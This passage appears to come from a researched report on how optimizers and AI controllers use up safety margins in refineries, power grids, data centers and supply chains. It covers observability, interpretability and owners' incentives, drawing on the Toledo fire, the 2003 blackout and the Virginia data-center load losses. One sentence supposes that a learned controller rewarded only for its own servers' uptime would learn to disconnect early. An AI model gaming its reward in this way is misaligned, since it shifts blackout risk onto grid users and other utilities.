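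These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Even then, the Act will not require a separate trip with its own sensor. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Its closest match to the refinery's safeguards is the requirement that a person be able to intervene, a layer that analysts expect to fail one time in ten.

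It is also unclear how many optimizers the Act will cover. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could apply to an AI that dispatches power stations. But the Act's introductory text, as adopted in 2024, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centers. On that narrower reading, an AI that monitors a data center for fires would be high-risk, while one that saves electricity by running the servers closer to their maximum temperature might not be.

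## Who can see how much margin is left?

The EU's AI Act relies on a person to step in when a high-risk system goes wrong. Restraint, the claim that operators restrict or switch off controllers they distrust, assumes that operators notice when there is trouble. Both depend on observability, which is how well people can work out a system's state, including its remaining margin, from the measurements they have.

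Someone overseeing an optimizer may need to know the current value of the variable it controls, how close the system is to failure, and why the controller acted as it did. For a furnace, these might be the present temperature, the temperature at which its aging tubes would burst, and why the controller added fuel a minute ago. A thermometer shows only the present temperature. More thermometers would make that reading more reliable but would show little about the condition of the metal.

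### What refinery instruments leave out

Refineries measure temperatures, pressures and flows densely. Engineers have to estimate product quality between laboratory results, as they did at the Melaka refinery, but the next result shows whether the estimate was wrong.

Corrosion and other damage to metal can go unnoticed for much longer. Inspectors measure the wall of a pipe at selected points, often years apart, and calculate how long it will last:

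remaining life = (present thickness − minimum safe thickness) ÷ corrosion rate

Suppose a pipe has 2 millimeters to spare and loses 0.1 a year, so it has 20 years left. Under a common American rule, the next inspection should come within half that time, or ten years. Soon after an inspection, an optimizer starts running the pipe hotter, though still within its temperature limit, and the corrosion rate rises to 0.25 millimeters a year. The spare metal is gone after eight years, two years before anybody looks, and every temperature reading in the meantime was acceptable. (Many hazardous pipes have a maximum interval of five years, which would catch this case but not a fivefold increase in corrosion.)

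The controller in this example stayed within all its listed limits while using up the margin on one that nobody had listed. Similarly, sulfur rose before the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery but stayed within the unit's design limits.

The industry's answer is the integrity operating window, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) sets out in a recommended practice. Chemical Engineering defines these windows as limits on process variables that can affect equipment integrity if the process strays outside the limits for a set length of time. According to Inspectioneering (2018), damage should be predictable and reasonably slow inside the window but may accelerate or take an unexpected form outside it. Nobody can measure metal loss every minute, so the window instead uses variables that instruments can measure, such as temperature.

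The Mistras Group, an inspection company, lists three levels of limit:

- Beyond a critical limit, damage could come so quickly that operators have to act at once.
- Exceeding a standard limit for a specified time could speed up the damage or start a new kind, as Inspenet explains.
- Informational limits are mainly for specialists, such as corrosion engineers, who use them to predict the equipment's long-term condition.

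Refineries need these windows partly because the original design limits may no longer fit. AIChE notes that many units now run at higher throughputs than before, often on feeds that differ from the original design.

A window helps only if somebody acts on it. Engineers can enter a critical or standard limit into MPC as a constraint, and the controller will then run up to that limit whenever doing so is profitable. They may never enter the informational limits, although these cover the slow damage that an optimizer could cause. A pipe may also tolerate two hours above a standard limit but not 200, and an ordinary MPC constraint does not track the total time spent above a limit.

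API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) explains that the windows do not typically control damage from short, unexpected upsets, such as the cracking of stainless steel in low drains during startup. Refiners prevent that cracking by draining and drying the equipment first. The windows also cannot cover a form of damage that nobody has thought of. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *PSM Damage Mechanism Requirements* describes how the state tries to close that gap by requiring employers to analyze how each process unit could deteriorate, give the report to the people who work there, and keep it for the life of the unit.

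Inspections eventually test the windows too. If a pipe has lost more metal than expected, the window was too wide or the inspectors missed a cause. This is feedback, like MPC's correction of its forecasts, but each cycle takes years instead of a minute.

### The Toledo fire

Operators can also see the right measurement and not understand it. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes such a case in Ohio on September 20, 2022, involving naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid.

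1. A leak in the morning forced the refinery to shut down the unit that normally treats the naphtha. The crude distillation tower kept running, and by late afternoon naphtha was overfilling a drum at the top of it.
2. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to send the naphtha to another tower, which was handling only vapor at the time. That tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas mix drum, a vessel that normally contains only gas for the furnaces and boilers.
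3. The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The control room did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, and 55 alarms arrived in those seven minutes.
4. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining the drum as fast as they could when they released naphtha onto the ground. The vapor ignited at 6:46 and killed them both.

The control console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., or about one every 12 seconds. The usual threshold for an alarm flood, at which an operator can no longer respond effectively, is ten alarms in ten minutes. The console was above that threshold for nearly 12 hours. The day before, it averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour.

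The most frequent of these alarms in the last hour or so pointed to the source of the trouble. It reported a high flow into the mix drum from the plant with the overflowing tower, and at 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04, after the fire had started.

Other instruments were misleading. One of the mix drum's two level gauges calculated the depth of liquid from its weight, and staff had calibrated it for a solution of amine in water. Naphtha is about a third lighter, so the gauge stuck at around 67% while the drum overflowed. On the drum at the top of the crude tower, the operators did not know that, after an earlier modification, water spilled into the naphtha outlet when the water gauge read 69% instead of 100%.

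Most of this had happened at the refinery before, during an upset in 2019. Operators opened the same valve, naphtha flowed through the same bypass, and the mix drum filled. One gauge read 100% and the other leveled off at about 65%. Staff drained the drum safely that time. The refinery's investigation led to two actions, both to stop a different piece of equipment from plugging, and neither to prevent another overflow.

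Toledo is evidence about human oversight rather than MPC, because an operator told investigators that "almost everything's in manual" by the time the drum filled. Every account of safe AI control includes human oversight somewhere. The refinery relied on operators to respond to the high-level alarm. It had considered an automatic control that would have closed the valve, but never installed it. A display comparing the flow into each vessel with the flow out might also have revealed the overflow. The CSB had recommended both kinds of protection to BP after Texas City.

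The usual alarm statistics might not have exposed the problem. The industry standard recommends that a console be in alarm flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, which could all fall in one shift.

### State estimation on the grid

Grid operators have long used the kind of cross-check that Toledo lacked. It is called state estimation, and it combines thousands of imperfect measurements with the equations that govern power flow. The program looks for the voltages across the network that best fit all the measurements together, by minimizing

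sum of ((measured value − calculated value) ÷ typical error of the meter)²

In a simple case, one line carries power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 50 out. These readings cannot all be right because the substation does not create power. If the meters are equally accurate and losses are negligible, the best fit is 103.3 in, and 56.7 and 46.7 out. A much larger mismatch would suggest that a meter has failed or that a switch is not in the position the program assumes. With only two of the three meters, the program could calculate the third flow but could not detect an error.

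The result describes the grid as it is now. To find the distance to failure, operators run a second calculation that removes one line or generator at a time and checks whether the remaining equipment would stay within its limits. This calculation applies the N-1 rule and gives operators a more explicit figure for their margin than a refinery has for most of its pipe walls.

The figure covers only what the model includes. State estimation was first developed for the high-voltage transmission network, which has many meters. The distribution networks that deliver power to streets and buildings have far fewer, and household meters often report too late to help an operator during an emergency.

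Equipment behind the customer's meter is even harder to see. Suppose a town uses 50 megawatts while its rooftop solar panels produce 30. The operator sees a demand of 20 megawatts. If a voltage disturbance disconnects all the panels, the demand the operator sees jumps to 50 megawatts within seconds, even though the town is using no more power than before.

Protection settings are a third gap. The estimate may show that the voltage at a solar plant is 432 kilovolts, but the remaining margin depends on whether the plant's protection trips at 433 or 440. Some Spanish plants tripped too early in 2025, which someone could have foreseen by comparing the settings at each plant but not from any meter on the line.

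### The 2003 blackout

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003, shows how an operator can lose sight of the margin. At about 2:14 p.m. the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators did not know this, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Like the operators at Toledo, who had too many alarms to interpret, they kept running a system whose condition they had misunderstood.

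The first important line failed at 3:05 p.m. because it sagged into a tree. Its measured current was well within the permitted range, at less than half of the line's rated load. The rating is valid only if somebody keeps the trees cut back, and no instrument in the control room measured the gap between the line and the trees. That gap was an unlisted limit, like the thinning wall of a pipe. Two more lines then failed in much the same way as they took on extra load.

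The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to help, but its state estimator was not working properly for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to turn them back on. Once the runs resumed, the estimator could not find a solution because its data did not include the loss of another line. It was working normally again at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the cascade became unstoppable.

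BTW Media argues against blaming the software. It reports that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 3:05, although it was weaker than the operators understood. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and blames the decisions of people and organizations, including the failure to manage trees. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. It found that FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", as Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported, and that disconnecting part of the Cleveland area would have stopped the blackout.

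FirstEnergy's operators needed the lost information to justify that remedy. A utility will not deliberately cut off customers in a large city unless its operators are confident that the alternative is worse, and FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to think so. An AI dispatcher connected to the same data would have had no better grounds for acting. It would need some sign that the data had stopped, such as a regular test alarm whose absence triggers a warning elsewhere.

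### Workloads that the building operator cannot see

A data center's cooling is about as well measured as a refinery column, and modern chips report their own temperatures. The missing information is usually about the computing work.

In many data centers the servers belong to tenants, and the company that runs the building does not know what they will compute next, which affects how quickly they would overheat if cooling stopped. In the earlier example, a 5-kilowatt unit with a margin of 25 degrees had about a minute after cooling stopped. At 1 kilowatt the same margin lasts about five minutes. The thermometer shows the same temperature in both cases, so an optimizer that learned from a period of light work when to relax the cooling could relax it too much during a heavy job.

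The grid operator can see even less. It can measure the data center's total demand, but cannot tell from that which jobs are about to start or at what voltage the building will switch to backup power, as the Virginia data centers did in 2024. Large training jobs make demand harder to predict because thousands of chips may pause and resume together. The companies that schedule the work know much of this in advance. They could share a forecast of their power demand without revealing what they are computing, so a lack of sensors is not the main obstacle.

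### Orders without sales

In logistics, the limits on what people can see come mostly from the boundaries between firms. A manufacturer sees the wholesaler's orders, the wholesaler sees the retailer's, and often only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small invented example shows how this produces the bullwhip effect. Each firm aims to hold one week's stock, expects next week to be like this week, and receives deliveries at once. Every order therefore replaces what the firm just sold and adjusts its stock to the new level of demand:

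order = this week's demand + (this week's demand − last week's demand)

In week 2, customers start buying 110 units a week instead of 100.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales leads to an 80% jump in production, then a fall to 40% below the starting level. Each firm has followed its own rule correctly. If all three could see the retailer's sales and based their stock on those, the manufacturer would make 140 units in week 2 and 110 from then on.

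Replacing each firm's planner with a learned model would not solve the problem if each model still received only its own firm's orders. A good model might identify a temporary spike from past data and respond less sharply, but it would be estimating something the retailer knows.

The margin is also hidden further up the supply chain. If a company's two suppliers buy the same part from one factory, a fire there stops both. The company's stock records and order history may not mention that factory, so the company can appear to have a backup supplier when it doesn't.

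### Reading a controller's reasons

The third thing an overseer may want is an explanation of the controller's action. MPC has a real advantage here because its limits and its model are both available to read. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, set out the basic relation. Each controlled variable changes by the sum of the controller's moves, each multiplied by a fixed number called a gain:

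change in a variable = gain 1 × move 1 + gain 2 × move 2 + ...

Suppose MPC cuts the feed to a distillation column, and the operator wants to know why. An engineer finds that the pressure drop across the column is at its limit and that each extra tonne of feed would raise the pressure drop by two units. To confirm the explanation, the engineer can solve the control problem again offline with a looser limit and see whether the cut disappears. When engineers commission MPC, they also record which input normally controls each important variable, so they can compare later behavior with what is normal.

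A learned policy has no such table. Even a small neural network with 50 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 10 outputs has about 81,000 adjustable numbers, none of which represents a pressure limit or a price. An engineer can change one input slightly and measure how the output changes. The result is similar to a gain, but it may hold only near the present conditions, and it does not show what purpose the response served in training. Hard limits around the policy make part of its behavior easier to explain, because a log can record when a limit blocked an action.

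Some AI tools used by utilities don't have even this much of a record. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards, though this was one person's judgment, not a survey result. An opinion piece in Utility Dive comes to a similar conclusion about security software. If a tool reduced 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts, it argues, most utilities could not later explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. Across industries, *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organizations say they do not fully oversee what the accounts of their AI agents and other AI tools do.

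Some parts of the expert's complaint are easier to fix than others. A utility can record what a system read and did by saving the inputs, the model version and the output. Without that record, it can't investigate even an obvious error. Explaining why the system acted as it did is harder. Asking a language model for its reasons only produces another output, which may not describe what caused the action. But a utility with a complete record could at least run the system again with one input changed and see whether the output changes.

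On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations. They also have to disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

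The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Read literally, this covers a conventional dispatch program as well as a neural network. The breadth is useful because a hidden margin is dangerous whether or not the program is called AI. But an inventory shows only where AI is in use, and a utility could file a complete and accurate one without being able to explain any single decision. A stronger audit would pick a few past decisions at random and ask the utility to reproduce them, including the data the system read and the limits that applied.

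### The case for opaque models

This comparison arguably makes MPC look better than it is. The controller on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 44 inputs and 64 controlled variables, so it can have up to 2,816 gains. When it cannot satisfy every limit, it gives up the lower-ranked ones first. Elnawawi and colleagues show that tightening a single limit can reverse the direction in which another variable should move, so that the controller suddenly cuts the feed or uses more steam. They find that common commercial products present all this in static tables that even experienced users find hard to use, and that there are still problems that researchers described two decades earlier.

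The objection is strong, because if operators often could not follow MPC and refineries still came to little visible harm from it, readable reasons can hardly have been a main cause of Containment. An operator on shift may find a large MPC about as mysterious as a neural network. The difference is that an engineer with several days to study the MPC's gains and limits can usually work out why it acted as it did. Readability is therefore more useful for correcting a controller, and for noticing that someone has moved a limit, than for stopping an emergency.

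Learned models can also help people detect conditions they could not see before. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data on the vegetation near its lines. In 2003 the missing measurement was the distance between a line and a tree. A model that estimates this distance would be valuable even if nobody could explain how it works, because somebody can drive out and measure the gap. Inspectors can similarly check a model's estimate of corrosion at the next inspection.

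A model whose reasoning is opaque can still improve what people know about the distance to failure. This works best when the model's estimates are only advisory and somebody checks them against the physical equipment. It works less well if an optimizer uses the estimates to decide how hard to run the equipment. Suppose a model overestimates the remaining thickness of a pipe, the optimizer runs the pipe hotter, and the control room displays the same estimate. The operator then has no independent evidence of a problem, just as the column with one shared pressure sensor had no independent trip. A separate thickness measurement would provide that evidence, if the plant takes it before the extra heat has used up the metal.

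## Who gains from using up margin, and who pays when it is gone?

An owner who knows how much margin is left still has to decide how much of it to keep. Margin costs money every day, in lost yield, idle lines or unsold stock. The loss it prevents may never happen, and if it does, part of it may fall on someone else.

### When an owner stops cutting the margin

A profit-seeking owner gives up another step of margin as long as

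extra profit per year > extra chance of an accident per year × what the accident would cost the owner

In an invented example, a furnace runs 30 degrees below the temperature that would damage it. Each 5 degrees of this margin the owner gives up earns the owner $120,000 a year and doubles the yearly chance of an accident, which starts at 0.025%. An accident would cost the owner $50 million and other people $150 million.

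| Margin cut | Extra chance of accident | Extra profit | Extra expected loss, owner | Extra expected loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 25 degrees | 0.025% | $120,000 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| 25 to 20 | 0.05% | $120,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 to 15 | 0.1% | $120,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 15 to 10 | 0.2% | $120,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 to 5 | 0.4% | $120,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

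The owner stops at 10 degrees, because the next step would earn $120,000 and cost $200,000. An owner who had to count everyone's losses would stop at 20, because going from 20 to 10 earns $240,000 a year but adds $150,000 to the owner's expected loss and $450,000 to other people's.

An accident is four times as likely with a 10-degree margin as with a 20-degree one, and the owner bears a quarter of the cost. The fourfold risk corresponds to the one-quarter share because the risk in this example grows by a constant factor with each degree of margin lost. An owner who bore 1% of the cost would accept about a hundred times the risk that an owner who bore all of it would. Real risks grow less regularly, but an owner who bears a smaller share of the loss will still keep a thinner margin.

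The same arithmetic produces Pull, the claim that optimizers use steadiness to operate nearer the limits. Suppose MPC halves the chance of an accident at every margin. The step from 10 to 5 degrees now costs the owner only $100,000, so the owner takes it, and the yearly chance of an accident ends up at 0.4%, exactly where it was before MPC. The owner has converted the whole safety improvement into yield. (If the risk rose more steeply near the edge, some of the improvement would remain.)

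In practice the incentive to keep margin can be weaker still, because the person who chooses the margin is often a manager, not the owner. If the chance of an accident is 0.4% a year, a manager who stays five years has a 98% chance of leaving before an accident happens, after five years of good yields. Owners also cannot lose more than they have. The company that owned the Philadelphia refinery filed for bankruptcy a month after the 2019 explosion there.

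### Refineries and the price of gasoline

A refiner bears much of the cost of its own accidents. Most of the damage from the 2025 fire at Martinez was to PBF Energy's own plant. A refiner also loses output during repairs, may have to compensate workers and neighbors, and will probably pay more for insurance. Insurance preserves the refiner's incentive to keep margin only if the premium depends on that margin. An insurer's inspector might notice a missing relief valve, but would probably not notice that a furnace now runs 3 degrees hotter.

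On February 18, 2015, part of ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, exploded. While its catalytic cracker was on standby for a repair, hydrocarbons flowed backward through the unit into a device that uses high-voltage electricity to remove dust from flue gas, and a spark ignited them. The CSB found that a valve meant to hold back the hydrocarbons with a layer of catalyst had worn away over about six years of operation. It also found that managers had reused a 2012 departure from procedure without a sufficient hazard analysis. Four workers had minor injuries, and a large piece of debris landed within a few feet of a tank containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

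The refinery ran at reduced capacity for more than a year. Few refineries outside California make the gasoline blend the state requires, so replacement supplies were slow to arrive. In 2016, the RAND Corporation estimated that the explosion had cost California motorists about $2.4 billion by raising gasoline prices about 40 cents a gallon for a prolonged period. That is plausible, because Californians buy roughly 40 million gallons a day, and at that volume an extra 40 cents a gallon adds up to $2.4 billion in five months. Seven months after the explosion, ExxonMobil agreed to sell the refinery for about $537 million, less than a quarter of the estimated cost to motorists.

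Much of the $2.4 billion was a transfer from motorists to other refiners, which received the higher price, so society as a whole lost less than motorists did. But a company with several refineries in one isolated market could use the higher price at its other refineries to recover part of what it lost at the damaged one, so it would have less reason to prevent the accident.

The cracker at Torrance, like the one at Superior, was not in normal operation at the time, so the accident provides little evidence about MPC. But it shows that the owner's losses can be a small part of the total, even in the industry where those losses are largest.

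### Grid companies under opposite pressures

An American utility that owns power lines usually earns a regulated return on the money it invests. If that return is 10%, a new $100 million line earns the utility $10 million a year, while $1 million of sensors that let an old line safely carry more power earn it $100,000 a year. The utility therefore has a reason to build margin but little reason to use up what it has. A refiner is in nearly the opposite position, so Pull is weaker for the utility.

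Customers bear congestion costs when a line is full, because a cheap power station behind it has to produce less and a more expensive one elsewhere has to produce more. If the two charge $20 and $50 per megawatt-hour, each extra megawatt the line is allowed to carry saves $30 an hour. Regulators want those savings too, and in 2021 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered line owners to adjust their ratings to the actual air temperature, because a line can safely carry more on a cold day. An optimizer that uses this extra capacity gives up very little protection.

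When power fails, customers bear most of the loss. The task force on the 2003 blackout cited estimates of $4–10 billion for the United States alone. Utilities' terms of service commonly limit what they owe for an interruption, and courts have added further limits. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. Con Edison had already been found grossly negligent, but in 1985 the state's highest court rejected Strauss's claim against it because the landlord, not Strauss, was the customer for the stairway lighting.

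If each megawatt-hour not delivered costs customers $10,000 and the utility $100 in lost revenue, the utility bears about 1% of the loss. By the rule above, it would tolerate about a hundred times too much risk if it considered only its own revenue. This is a good reason to make N-1 compulsory instead of letting companies choose their own margin. Fines for breaking a reliability standard can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, but they depend on the violation and may not match the damage.

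Customers gain from lower congestion costs and suffer from blackouts, so an AI dispatcher that trades lower costs against blackout risk is partly acting on their behalf. But customers do not choose the margin, and in a blackout, a factory that saves on power may have very different losses from a household that depends on a ventilator.

### The Virginia data centers

Data centers can protect themselves in a way that moves the risk onto the grid. When a short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip, a data center switches to batteries within a fraction of a second. Its servers keep running, and its generators start if it does not return to the grid. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services giving personal views, explains the reasoning in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*: "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything".

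A 40-megawatt site that disconnects makes little difference to a large grid. If a hundred such sites disconnect at once, power stations are suddenly producing 4,000 megawatts more than the grid is using. This excess raises the grid's frequency, and voltage also rises because the lines are lightly loaded.

This has happened on a large scale in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. The July 2024 loss of about 1,500 megawatts began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's automatic controls tried to reconnect it several times, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. The dips lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered voltage in the area to 25–40% of normal. The utility's equipment worked properly and disconnected none of the data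 centers.

Most of the loss happened because many of the sites had a scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. It is sensible for a utility to reconnect a line several times, since many faults clear by themselves, and for a data center to switch away from a supply that keeps failing, but nobody had checked how the two practices would work together.

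Two years later the loss was more than twice as large. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, and Dominion, the local utility, presented preliminary findings in August. In those slides, Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the sequence:

1. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line. The apparent cause was overheating from incorrectly tightened bolts.
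2. Protective relays cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or at most 50 milliseconds. As in 2024, the line tried to reconnect several times.
3. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power, and the voltage rose.
4. About a minute later, another 1,099 megawatts followed. PJM attributes this second wave to the high voltage that the first had caused.

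The two waves total 4,069 megawatts, while PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts and demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869, or 22%. The figures were preliminary and do not quite match.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that failed | Lightning arrester | Conductor joint |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency (normally 60 hertz) | 60.047 | 60.092 |
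| Return to the grid | Hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

In both cases, people had chosen the protection settings in advance, and equipment applied them. No AI decided to disconnect anything, although some of the buildings probably house AI. The events are relevant because a learned controller choosing the settings would have the same incentive. If it were rewarded only for keeping its own servers running, it would learn to disconnect early.

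The second wave followed the same pattern as the Iberian blackout, except that the disconnections stopped. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Between 7:56:15 and 7:56:45, the flow from PJM to neighboring grids grew by about 3,200 megawatts, so utilities with no connection to the Virginia data centers helped absorb the surplus.

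Neither event caused a blackout, and the official accounts give no cost in dollars. The data centers mainly passed on risk. In August, PJM wrote that the grid had not suffered significant reliability impacts. But in November, when it was asking for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that such transfers had posed serious threats to reliability and safety. Both statements can be true of a near miss, but the later wording also supported PJM's request.

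The trend supports PJM's case better than PJM's wording does. The same area also lost about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. According to Savalia, NERC counted two data-center losses of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many above 100. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030.

### Rules for large loads

As of July 2026, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centers. In its January 2025 review of the 2024 event, NERC had asked whether they should. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind. NERC (2026) addressed the alert's actions on modeling, monitoring, protection and control to the companies it already regulates, while it worked on rules for data centers. Those companies had to respond by August 3, but the alert is not an enforceable standard, as Owens, who runs an energy and AI data platform,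 points out in an opinion piece.

On July 16, six days before the second Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC (2026) opened drafts for comment in August. They cover the connection of new sites, the data owners must supply, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protection settings. The drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October and would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

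The two proposals differ on ride-through, which means staying connected during a disturbance. NERC planned its first standards without a minimum ride-through requirement and expects to add one in 2027. FERC also wants a plan for the later standards by March 1, 2027, according to *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* (Meier, 2026). PJM's proposal, filed on November 16, would require ride-through for voltage and frequency disturbances. If FERC accepts it, the rule takes effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones within a year. PJM argues that compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event.

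Texas moved earlier, with a ride-through rule that took effect on August 1, 2026. A NERC draft recommends it as a national baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. The first sites built to the Texas rule are about to start operating, which Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, takes as proof that a firm rule need not slow the market. But Cooper runs ON.energy, which has a commercial interest in such rules, and the new sites have not yet been through a major disturbance.

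Compliance will place a burden on the owners. Savalia writes that riding through a dip means letting the disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites need only different settings, but others need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through a dip at all. Owens describes a compromise that Irish grid operators have proposed. A site could switch to its batteries during a dip, but would generally have to draw at least 90% of its earlier demand from the grid again within half a second after the voltage recovers. This would protect the servers and restore demand before the surplus power could do much harm.

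### Lean stocks and full schedules

Lean production, which Toyota made famous, treats stock as waste and has parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. This saves money and exposes quality problems that large stocks of spare parts would hide. But a company that counts only its own costs will hold too little stock for rare supply disruptions.

The standard stock formula shows by how much. A company should hold enough that

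chance of not running out = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of a spare unit)

In the earlier warehouse example, forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 units. A spare unit costs the company $1, and a missing one costs it $19 in lost profit. The company should therefore have a 19 ÷ 20, or 95%, chance of having enough stock, which requires 33 extra units. If a missing unit also costs the customer $80, the chance should be 99 ÷ 100, which requires about 47. Competition makes it hard to hold those 14 additional units, because customers can compare prices before they buy but rarely know how much stock a seller keeps for emergencies.

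Airlines have the same problem with crews, aircraft and equipment. In late December 2022 a severe winter storm disrupted flights across the United States. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest canceled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over the holidays. Southwest uses its crews and aircraft intensively in normal times by moving them from city to city in long chains instead of returning them to a hub. When the storm interrupted those chains in Denver and Chicago, pilots and flight attendants ended up in the wrong places.

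Southwest used an optimizer to reassign crews after a disruption. Cancellations came in faster than the company could process them, so the optimizer was working from outdated information. Staff had to match crews to flights by hand, and some crew members waited on the phone for hours to report where they were. Unions had warned about the scheduling technology for years. Southwest's review put more weight on winter equipment, and the company bought more de-icing trucks. By either account, Southwest had saved money on something it would need only in a rare emergency.

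Passengers missed holidays and slept in airports, and the collapse cost Southwest more than $1.1 billion before tax, including over $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. In 2023 the Department of Transportation announced a $140 million penalty, most of it compensation for past and future passengers and $35 million of it a cash fine. In 2025 the department waived the last $11 million of the fine to credit Southwest for its spending on improving operations. Southwest therefore bore far more of the loss than a utility normally does after a blackout, largely because passengers can demand their money back, although refunds don't make up for harms such as missing a funeral.

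### Can the missing incentive be restored?

If contracts, reputation or regulation make owners pay for the losses they cause, it will be in their interest to keep enough margin. In the furnace example, an owner who had to pay other people's $150 million after an accident would stop at 20 degrees without being told which temperature to choose. But that amount is enough only if the owner is certain to have to pay it. If investigators trace only half of the accidents to the owner's decision, the payment has to be $300 million, and the threat of it has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying in full.

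Contracts work best when the person harmed is a party to them. A data center's contracts with its customers reward uninterrupted service, which strengthens the incentive to leave the grid early. A contract with the grid operator could weaken it. Savalia argues that the batteries and generators that now disconnect without warning could do so on request, for payment, and that sites offering this may get connected to the grid sooner. A grid operator is unlikely to trust such an offer from a site that has just disconnected on its own.

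A company's concern for its reputation restrains it only if customers know what happened and can go elsewhere. Millions of people knew about Southwest's collapse, yet the airline had record revenue the following year. A company that rents servers in Virginia has little reason to know that the data center it uses contributed to a surge on the grid, and would probably be pleased that its programs kept running. Toyota is a better example of learning from a loss, but it bore most of that loss itself. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off its supplies, Toyota had suppliers keep two to six months' worth of some computer chips, which helped it through the first part of the 2021 shortage.

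Regulation can address losses that contracts and reputation miss. In Texas, planners may assume the worst about a data center whose protection settings are in doubt. According to Savalia, the state's guidance is to model such a site as disconnecting, and not coming back, whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. Owners who can document better settings get credit for them. This gives owners a reason to disclose their settings, so planners do not have to discover every one themselves. There is also some evidence that the settings can be improved. Owens describes a large industrial plant on the Texas coast that dropped 400–700 megawatts eight times between 2020 and 2023, and rode through disturbances better after changes to its controls.

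The weakness of PJM's rule is its late deadline. If the rule takes effect as planned, existing sites will have until January 2028 to comply, three and a half years after the first Virginia event. Wind and solar plants had a similar problem. PJM began with voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards followed.

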